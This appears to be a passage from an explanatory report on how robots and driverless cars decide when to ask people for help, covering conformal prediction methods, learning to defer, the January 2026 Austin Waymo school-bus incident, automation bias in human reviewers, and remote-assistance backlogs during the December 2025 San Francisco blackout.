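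### What the guarantee assumes

New cases have to resemble the calibration cases. Examples from a tidy kitchen in daylight are a poor guide to a cluttered one at night. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases in the home where it will work, while the user explains what they meant. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, so this seems feasible.

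The right option also has to be on the list. If the fifth option passes the cut-off, the person can describe an action that the model didn't list. But the model works from a written description of the scene, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that this description is correct, so it doesn't cover perception errors. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the model may assign high confidence to the plastic one because it is the only bowl in the description.

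The person has to answer correctly, which real people don't always do.

Finally, the guarantee holds on average, not in each scene. Suppose nine scenes in ten are well lit, and the right option passes the cut-off in 94% of them. The overall rate would still be 85% even if the right option passed in only 4% of the dark scenes. The average also counts every error equally, so putting a metal bowl in a microwave counts the same as fetching the wrong drink. If errors in some tasks are much more harmful, the designer has to give those tasks their own calibration cases and a lower error target, or have the robot ask every time.

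### Adjusting the threshold as conditions change

One answer to the first of these limits is to keep adjusting the robot's caution while it works. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do this with a short rule that needs no assumption about where new cases come from:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ε* − *ℓ*)

Here *λ* is how boldly the machine acts, *ε* is the average loss it is allowed to cause, *ℓ* is the loss from its latest decision (between 0 and 1), and *η* sets the size of each adjustment to *λ*.

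A household robot could use this rule to decide when to ask. Here *λ* is the most doubt the robot can have and still act alone. It starts at 0.2, which means the robot needs at least 80% confidence. A wrong action counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0. With *ε* at 5% and *η* at 0.02, each decision without an error raises *λ* by 0.001, and each error lowers it by 0.019. These changes cancel out when one decision in 20 is wrong. If the family moves house and the robot starts making more mistakes, *λ* falls and the robot asks more often.

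Adding up all the adjustments over *t* decisions gives:

average loss = *ε* + (first *λ* − latest *λ*) / (*ηt*)

The last term shrinks towards zero as long as *λ* can't fall without limit. In this example, *λ* stops falling once it reaches 0, because the robot then asks about everything and makes no more errors, provided the person is always right. The average loss can therefore exceed the target by at most 11 percentage points after 100 decisions and 1.1 points after 1,000.

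So the robot could be wrong in 16% of its first 100 decisions without breaking the guarantee. The method also needs feedback after each decision on whether it was wrong, which a robot that puts away the wrong bowl may never get. There must be a cautious setting that brings the loss below the target within a fixed number of steps, whatever happens, and a car that is already too close to an obstacle has no such setting. Because the method learns from losses after they happen, it suits a robot that sometimes drops a parcel much better than one that could cause an explosion.

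Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a robot had to cross a busy space among pedestrians whose movements came from a real video. The target distance was two metres. At three of the four adjustment sizes, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the smallest size, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. A method that enlarged the areas where pedestrians might go took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every setting, sometimes because the robot stood still and people walked into it. Even in the new method's successful runs, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a pedestrian, because the method controls the average distance, not the smallest.

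### When the person is likely to do better

Conformal prediction looks only at the machine's doubt. A person may be no better at the same case, and then the question wastes time. Learning to defer compares the two:

hand the case over if person's expected loss + cost of asking < machine's expected loss

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a question as a loss of 0.02. In a foggy camera image, the machine would be wrong 30% of the time and an operator looking at the same image 40%. The machine should not ask the operator, although it may do better to stop or look again than to act on its own answer. In a clear image of an unusual vehicle, the machine would be wrong 10% of the time and the operator 1%, so it should ask. A rule that asks whenever the machine's confidence is below 80% would make the wrong choice in both cases, even if that confidence were perfectly calibrated.

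Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, trace the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. The model learns from cases labelled with both the right answer and the person's answer, so it can find the kinds of case in which the person tends to do better. But each expert has to label many examples, and engineers usually have to retrain the model when someone joins or leaves the team.

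Bary and colleagues propose a version for several experts that needs no such training. Conformal prediction first shortens the list of possible answers. If one remains, the machine gives it, and if several remain, the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling them apart. For example, if the valve robot can't decide between escaping gas and steam, it should ask an operator who distinguishes the two 95% of the time, even if another operator is better overall. An expert's score ignores past cases in which they gave an answer that is no longer on the list, so the score makes most sense if the expert has to choose from the list.

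They compared it with trained methods on everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions. With one of the three image models they used, the results against the most accurate trained method were:

| | Photographs, trained | Photographs, no training | Skin lesions, trained | Skin lesions, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Cases handed to an expert | 100% | 49% | 15% | 39% |
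| Labels needed from each expert | 50,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 840 |

The new version was about as accurate with far fewer labels. On the skin lesions, it combined a model and experts who were each right at most about 81% of the time into a system that was right almost 90% of the time. However, it also handed over more than twice as many of the skin lesion cases as the trained method, so the extra questions partly offset the saving in labels. On the photographs, the trained method caught up once each expert had labelled between 11,000 and 18,000 examples.

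No robot took part in these tests, and the skin-lesion experts were simulated. The new version also assumes that an expert is equally good at every image of the same kind. An operator may recognise steam easily in daylight but not at night, and only a trained method could learn that difference.

### Asking in the middle of a movement

KnowNo chooses between a handful of plans, but a robot can also run into trouble while carrying one out. INSIGHT, a system by Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), checks the outputs of the vision-language-action model (VLA) π<sub>0</sub>-FAST for signs of trouble. The VLA encodes each short stretch of movement as a series of tokens. For every token, INSIGHT records four numbers: the entropy, how improbable the chosen token was, and two estimates meant to separate ambiguity in the situation from gaps in the model's knowledge. Before the robot makes the movement,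 a small neural network uses these numbers from the whole series to estimate whether the robot needs help.

The researchers trained this network in two ways. In one, an expert marked every step in which the planned movement would not advance the task. In the other, the network learned only whether each run had succeeded or failed, which is much cheaper to record but doesn't show where things went wrong. A third method asked for help when the entropy passed a conformal cut-off, set to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. On 160 runs with a real arm in a toy kitchen, they compared each method's requests with the expert's marks:

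| Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on marked steps | 78% | 80% |
| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes only | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal cut-off on entropy | 82% | 32% |

The conformal method met its guarantee, missing 18% of the steps that needed help, but two in three of its requests were unnecessary. The guarantee limits only missed requests; the number of unnecessary ones depends on how good the underlying score is. INSIGHT did better because it used the pattern over a series of tokens, while the conformal method used a single number. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that averaging over a whole run hides the important moment.

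In real-time tests, the version trained on marked steps asked for help about seven times per failed run and 0.7 times per successful run. The version trained on outcomes asked 1.6 times per failed run and 0.1 times per successful run, and its first request in a failed run came later. Training on marked steps suits a robot that could break something, while training on outcomes is a better fit when failures do little harm.

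All the methods did worse when Karli and colleagues moved the objects or added new ones. The expert's marks are partly a matter of opinion, since it isn't always clear whether a movement helps. The scores measure how well the requests matched those marks, not how many tasks a person's help would have saved.

### A question or a helping hand

A robot that needs help may need information, or it may need someone to take the controls. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that distinguishes the two:

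1. The robot's control network proposes ten possible movements.
2. A second network predicts what the cameras would show after each one, and a vision-language model describes these outcomes in words.
3. Another vision-language model rates how well each outcome fits the instruction. It also rates the option "none of the above".
4. Conformal prediction removes the options with too little confidence.
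5. If one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm, and learns from the correction.

The third step needs care because the vision-language model tends to be overconfident. Suppose a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model almost always chooses one of them over "none of the above". The researchers instead have it list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then rate the movements for each meaning. If it gives a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 10%.

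They tested the system in simulation and on a real arm. In one task, the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones:

| Version | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control network alone | 35% | 35% |
| Picks the best-rated movement, without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| Full method, before learning from corrections | 85% | 65% |
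| Full method, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Calibration also reduced wrong actions on the ambiguous instructions from 8 in 20 to 2 in 20. After the robot had learned from corrections, it succeeded more often and no longer asked anyone to take over, but its wrong actions rose to 4 in 20. With so few trials, this could be chance, or a more capable robot may attempt some tasks it should still hand over. The success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether training has made the robot safer.

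With the new method, people had to intervene in about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. These figures count a question as one step, however long the user takes to answer it, but they also leave out the effort of watching the robot all the time, which the new method avoids.

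Yuan and colleagues assume that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the second network wrongly predicts that the cup will land in the bin, the robot can be confident about a movement that will fail. They also used only 80 calibration cases, so with an 85% target, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 77% to 92%.

### Learning which questions to ask

A machine that decides when to ask must also choose what to ask, because some questions are much more useful than others. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to choose its questions by reinforcement learning, in which it tried many tasks and was rewarded for doing well. If a user asks for "the cup" in a home with several, the robot has to search the rooms and then ask yes-or-no questions about colour, size or place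 until it knows which cup to bring.

The robot earned points for finishing the task, completing parts of it and asking useful questions. It lost points for taking too long or asking more questions than it was allowed. Another language model, which had a full description of each simulated home, worked out in advance which questions would be useful. For example, if all four cups are on the same table, asking about the colour helps but asking about the table doesn't.

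The rewards for useful questions raised the robot's success rate in homes it hadn't seen before from 34.9% to 89.8%. When only finishing the task earned a reward, it never succeeded. A robot trained to copy successful examples succeeded in 48.2% of tasks. On new tasks that needed more questions than those in training, the success rate of the robot trained with the question rewards fell to 65.2%.

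It also asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary. Ramrakhya and colleagues found that robots allowed to ask more questions succeeded more often, so a designer can choose how much interruption to accept for a given success rate.

Knowing the scene mattered at least as much as asking well. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, succeeded in 96.2% of tasks when it received a few examples and a complete written description of the home. When it had to explore the home and the description covered only what it had found so far, the rate fell to 61.8%. A real robot would also sometimes misread what it sees. In the simulation, every movement the robot chose worked as intended, and the user always knew the answer.

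### Doubt about the instruction and doubt about the sensors

Most of this research is about what the user wants or what the robot can do. Much less of it is about whether the sensors are right:

| Work | Where the researchers tested it | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues (KnowNo) | Real robots and simulation | The instruction |
| Lekeufack and colleagues | Simulation | Predictions, such as where pedestrians will walk |
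| Bary and colleagues | Image collections, no robot | What an image shows |
| Karli and colleagues (INSIGHT) | Real arm and simulation | The robot's own movements |
| Yuan and colleagues | Real arm and simulation | The instruction, and whether the robot can do the task |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | Simulation | The instruction |

None of the tests on real robots examined whether a robot asks for help at the right time when a sensor is faulty. A bad camera image might well raise the entropy of a VLA's movements, and INSIGHT could then ask for help, but a false image that looks believable might not raise the entropy.

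Conformal prediction has the same weakness with rare events as calibration. If the valve robot uses it to choose between "leak" and "no leak" with a 1% error target, and 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a leak, the software can remove "leak" from the list every time and still meet the target. The robot would then miss every leak without asking anyone.

The remedy is to calibrate "leak" separately, using only known leaks. The robot then keeps "leak" on the list unless its confidence in a leak is lower than in almost all of those cases. For a 1% target, this takes at least 99 known leaks. With 98, the formula requires the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which doesn't exist, so "leak" would stay on the list every time and the robot could never rule one out by itself. A plant that has had few leaks would need to stage some, and these would have to resemble real ones.

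Whether asking a person helps also depends on which of the two kinds of doubt is involved. A user who asked for "the bowl" knows which one they meant, so a clear question will usually settle the matter. An operator asked whether gas is escaping needs evidence to answer. If they can see only the reading from the robot's frozen detector, asking them takes time and adds no information.

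## How reliable the person's answer is

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote agent about it. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while it was still picking up students.

### The Austin school bus

The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a five-lane street at about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms stuck out on the driver's side. The Waymo, which had nobody in it, was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

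1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.
2. The stopped Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
4. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

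There was no crash. In September 2026 the NTSB still labelled this account preliminary, and it has not yet named a probable cause. CBS News reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The sequence of events is enough to examine how the question and the response to it were designed, but not to explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

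Waymo had already updated its software to fix a fault involving school buses. According to NHTSA's report on the December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles, the fault came from an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and finished updating its cars on 17 November.

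The updated cars are supposed to prioritize staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights over getting out of the way. But this doesn't help if a car wrongly concludes that the lights are off, which a remote agent's answer can lead it to do. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. It is unclear how many of the other incidents involved a remote agent.

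### What "No" could have meant

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" would have been correct for a school bus with its lights off, a yellow works lorry with its lights flashing, or a parked van. The car had no way to determine which of these the agent meant.

Separate questions would have made the mistake easier to catch. If the agent had said the vehicle wasn't a school bus, the car could have compared this with its own classification of a large yellow object with stop arms. If the agent had said it was a school bus with its signals off, the car could have checked again for flashing lights. The NTSB doesn't say whether the agent could have answered "unsure".

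Waymo's agents can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, see a 3D picture of what the car has detected and rewind the recording, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The NTSB has not said which of these the agent used or what they showed. The first three cars to pass drove between the Waymo and the bus, so they could have briefly hidden the stop arms, and a flashing light is dark part of the time. The agent might therefore have missed both signals in a quick look, in which case rewinding a few seconds would have helped.

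The passing cars might also have suggested to the agent that the bus wasn't loading. Suppose that 90% of drivers pass a stopped school bus when its signals are off and 30% pass when they are on. One passing car then triples the odds that the signals are off, and four independent ones multiply the odds by 81. But drivers copy each other, so the fourth car adds much less evidence than the first. Illegal passing is also common. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Nobody has established that the other cars influenced the agent, but a designer should assume that they could.

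### Whether one answer should release a hold

The Waymo was already in a safe state when it asked, so the agent's answer could do a lot of harm and little good beyond saving some time.

Suppose that passing a loading bus does 100 times as much harm as waiting for it needlessly. The car should then move only if the probability that the signals are active is below about 1%. Suppose also that agents are wrong 5% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. A "No" is then 19 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it divides the odds of active signals by 19:

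| Car's own probability of active signals | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 2.4% |

A single answer can justify moving only if the car had already estimated that the signals were probably off. If the probability based on its cameras was 90%, agents would also have to be wrong less than about once in 900 questions. This limit is much stricter than the break-even error rate of about 2.7% for reopening the gas valve in the earlier example.

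The NTSB hasn't published the car's own estimate. If the estimate was low, it may have been reasonable for the car to move based on the agent's answer, and the fault lay mainly in the car's perception and the agent's mistake. If the estimate was high, the software gave the agent's answer far too much weight.

Waiting would have been easy in either case, because a school bus folds in its stop arms, switches off its red lights and drives away when it has finished loading. The car could have waited until it detected one of these signs, and asked for help only if the bus stayed unusually long.

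A company can also reduce the number of such questions. Austin's school district asked Waymo not to operate while its buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, mentions the milder options of putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking services to keep the cars away from buses. As far as he knows, Waymo did neither.

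Koopman and Waymo also disagree about how urgent this was. Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations. To settle this, someone would have to count how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers each encountered, as well as how many they passed illegally.

### The promise to reject unsafe advice

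In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote assistance. All seven told him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

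Markey's office replied by citing the Austin case, in which a car followed wrong information and broke the law. The case shows that the promise does not always hold, though it may still hold for some kinds of advice.

Waymo's letter to the senator gives an example of advice that a car can check directly with its sensors. An agent proposes a route around an obstacle, but the car detects a cyclist about to enter that route, so it waits. In Austin, the agent instead supplied a fact that the car had requested, presumably because its sensors had left some doubt. If the car uses the same sensors to check the answer, it has little basis for rejecting it.

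A collision check wouldn't have helped either, because the lane ahead of the Waymo was probably clear. The danger was that a child might step out from behind the bus. To reject the person's answer, the car would need a separate rule, such as never passing a possible school bus while its cameras show a stop arm.

The companies also gave very different figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent:

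| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 35 mph travels almost 5 metres in that time. No comparable limit exists for remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself. A delay this short should matter much less when the car has already stopped.

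The senator's office asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence contributed to the mistake in Austin. Neither seems likely. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture 150 milliseconds old should have shown them, though the delay on that connection could have been much longer.

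None of the seven companies would disclose the most useful number, how often its agents help, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the known mistakes. Waymo also withheld details of incidents involving remote assistance, calling them confidential business information. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

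### When the machine's guess misleads the person

A remote agent can be wrong because of what the machine shows them. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review, combined experiments on software that advises doctors. When the advice was wrong, doctors who received it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who worked without it.

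The effect can be much larger. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
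| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The ratings require fine distinctions, so people might resist a wrong suggestion about a school bus more easily.

The effect of a machine's suggestion on the person's answer matters more when the machine asks for help than when it always gives advice, because it asks about the cases in which it is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an operator working alone makes mistakes in 5% of cases. A right suggestion lowers this to 2%, and a wrong one raises it to 50%. If the machine's guess is wrong in 20% of the cases it asks about, showing the guess raises the operator's overall error rate to 11.6%. With these figures, showing the guess reduces errors only if it is wrong in less than about 6% of those cases.

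One remedy is to have the person answer before seeing the machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion, in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with only adding an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, so an operator's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a design works.

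Automation bias in its usual form doesn't explain the agent's answer in Austin. The car had stopped and asked about a school bus. If that influenced the agent at all, it should have made "yes" more likely. The car's software may have made the opposite mistake, by accepting the agent's answer over its own evidence. The companies' assurances could make this worse, because an agent who believes that the car will reject bad advice has less reason to be careful, while the car may treat the agent's answer as final.

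### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

A remote agent may see many harmless buses for each one that is loading. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

Measuring performance by the percentage of correct answers, as is usual, can hide this problem. Suppose an agent is asked 1,000 times whether a bus's signals are active, and they are active in 20 cases. If the agent misses 30% of those 20 and gets everything else right, 99.4% of the answers are correct. An agent who always says "No" without looking scores 98% and is faster.

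Waymo told the senator that it measures its agents on "correctness and handling time". It should score correctness separately for buses with active signals, if it doesn't already. It could also mix recorded cases with known answers into agents' work, so that they see loading buses more often.

Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds to a quarter of them but can't tell true from false will miss about three in four real emergencies.

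A similar pattern appears in hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 99% of the alarms on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm the more of these they had received in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift could have caused both the alarms and the delays.

False alarms don't always have this effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined warnings of possible collisions at five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at the centres with more false warnings weren't more likely to ignore them, possibly because controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens and judge each warning for themselves. A remote agent who receives only a question and a short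 video clip has less information to judge from.

### How long a person needs

People can react before they understand what is happening. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. They were slower when they had been holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

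The average response time is a poor basis for a deadline, because some people take much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The operator in the Tempe crash had only 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact.

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver touches the controls or begins to steer or brake. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) instead measured how well people understood a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a map. Placement became more accurate with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Judgements of the other cars' speeds were still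 improving at 20 seconds.

A remote agent is in a similar position, because each question may come from a different car on a different street. Checking one bus for a stop arm should take less time than mapping a whole road, but the agent may first have to work out which vehicle the question is about. Waymo says that its cars receive an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission. The agent takes most of that time, since the signal's round trip to a US centre takes about a third of a second. Pressing agents to answer faster therefore saves more time than improving the connection, but it also gives them less time to look.

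The answer also becomes less reliable while the agent thinks, because the scene can change. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 10 metres in 7 seconds. The car should therefore check for changes since the moment the agent was looking at before it moves.

### Questions a person can answer

A list of possible answers can help people decide. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a randomised trial in which people classified images and text. Some received lists of a fixed length, and others received conformal prediction sets, whose length depends on the model's confidence. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people with the conformal sets were more accurate. One likely reason is that the length of the list showed them which cases needed more care.

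The benefit depends on the task. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that on easy images, prediction sets were no better than a single guess or a fixed-length list, and sometimes worse. The sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small, on images unlike the model's training data, which is where a robot is most likely to need help.

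Whether people should be able to answer outside the list is harder to decide. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 participants in which people did better when they had to choose from the list. Requiring this suits a task in which an occasional error does little harm. But a list that contains the right answer 95% of the time omits it in 1 case in 20, and the person then has to give a wrong answer. If the machine could hurt someone, letting the person answer "none of these" seems worth a small loss in average accuracy.

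Some experimental evidence also supports an "unsure" button, although it comes from research on eyewitnesses. Weber and Perfect (2012) showed people a film of a staged crime and later asked whether a particular person was the culprit. Few said they didn't know unless the researchers offered that answer. When the researchers offered it, the remaining identifications were more accurate. A remote agent may likewise guess if the screen shows only "yes" and "no".

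For important decisions, the machine can ask a second person. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies of breast-cancer screening in which two people read each X-ray and settled disagreements by arbitration. Compared with a single reader, this method found roughly 8% more cancers and recalled about 6% fewer women for further tests. So a second opinion can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms, but by much less than it would if the two readers' errors were independent.

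A second agent's answer adds less information when the same thing can mislead both agents. In the table for the Austin bus, two independent "No"s lower the probability that the signals are active from 90% to 2.4%. If half of each agent's mistakes have a shared cause, such as a passing car that hides the stop arms in the video, the probability falls only to about 20%. The second agent should therefore see a different camera view or a later moment, and shouldn't see the first agent's answer.

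A better question about the bus might be "What is the large vehicle on the left doing?", with four answers: a school bus with its lights flashing or a stop arm out, a school bus with neither, another kind of vehicle, and "can't tell". The support for each part of such a design varies:

| Feature | How it would apply to the bus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Live video with the vehicle marked, and the last few seconds on repeat | Mainly judgement |
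| The person answers first | The screen doesn't show the car's guess until the agent has replied | Experiments on advice from software |
| Listed alternatives | Four answers instead of "yes" or "no" | Experiments with images and text, with mixed results |
| An "unsure" reply | "Can't tell" keeps the car where it is | An experiment with eyewitnesses |
| Enough time | No pressure to answer quickly while the car is safely stopped | Experiments with drivers, but the right limit is a judgement |
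| A second opinion | Another agent checks before the car passes a possible school bus | Studies of X-ray screening, and calculation |
| Agreement before moving | The car stays put if its own cameras still show active signals | Judgement and calculation |

None of these experiments involved remote agents helping driverless vehicles. A company could test the whole design fairly easily by replaying recorded scenes to its own agents with different versions of the question and counting how often they would have released a car that should have stayed still.

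The machine also needs a plan for when no usable answer comes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered should still be safe, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Similarly, a car that has stopped for a school bus should stay where it is until the bus has finished loading. It should do the same if the reply is "unsure" or if two agents disagree.

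## When many machines ask at once

A remote agent who knows the right answer can still give it too late if other machines are asking at the same time. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped abruptly at dark junctions with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle of the junctions.

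### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm its choice, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of a Saturday power outage. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and says they worked well in smaller outages.

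Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If all these stops were at dark signals, the cars made one stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops. One car can stop many times, and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

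SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive, but Waymo didn't pause its service until the evening. Koopman, the safety engineer who also criticised Waymo's handling of school buses, told Fortune that the company should have paused service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the cars' software seemed to work but the company couldn't help so many of them at once.

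Before Waymo published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggested several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. He also suspected that Waymo, like other companies he had seen in the industry, had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its agents could handle. Waymo's account partly supports this last explanation because it confirms the backlog, but it doesn't describe how the company managed it.

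Some cars may have been waiting for answers they didn't need. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that a car may ask for more context "even if the ADS [the driving software] can confidently proceed", and that the car settles the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. On an ordinary day, an unnecessary question takes a few seconds of an agent's time, but in a backlog it also delays every car behind it in the queue.

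### How the queue builds up

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The company keeps the number of requests confidential, so the reply times and request rates below are assumptions.

If each reply takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they make 50 requests a minute, which keeps only about a third of the agents busy.

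Now suppose that a blackout affects 1,000 of the cars, and that each of them asks again after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,000 carry on as before. At first, the fleet makes about 233 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 93 a minute. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for one answer doesn't ask another question. The queue settles when the cars ask only as fast as the agents can reply:

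1,000 / (5 + *w*) + 2,000 / (60 + *w*) = 140

where *w* is the time in minutes from a request to its reply. The solution is about 4.2 minutes. Each car in the blackout then spends almost as much time waiting as driving, so about 460 of the 1,000 are waiting at any moment.

The result depends heavily on how long a reply takes:

| Agent's time per reply | Replies per minute | Wait for a reply | Cars waiting in the blackout |
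|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 210 | About 40 seconds | About 115 |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 4.2 minutes | About 460 |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 17.6 minutes | About 780 |

A junction crowded with people and cars probably takes longer to assess than an ordinary scene, so the agents may slow down just when requests increase. The calculation also assumes that any agent can answer any question. Waymo's agents handle only the types of request they are certified for, so the capacity for questions about dark signals could be lower than calculated.

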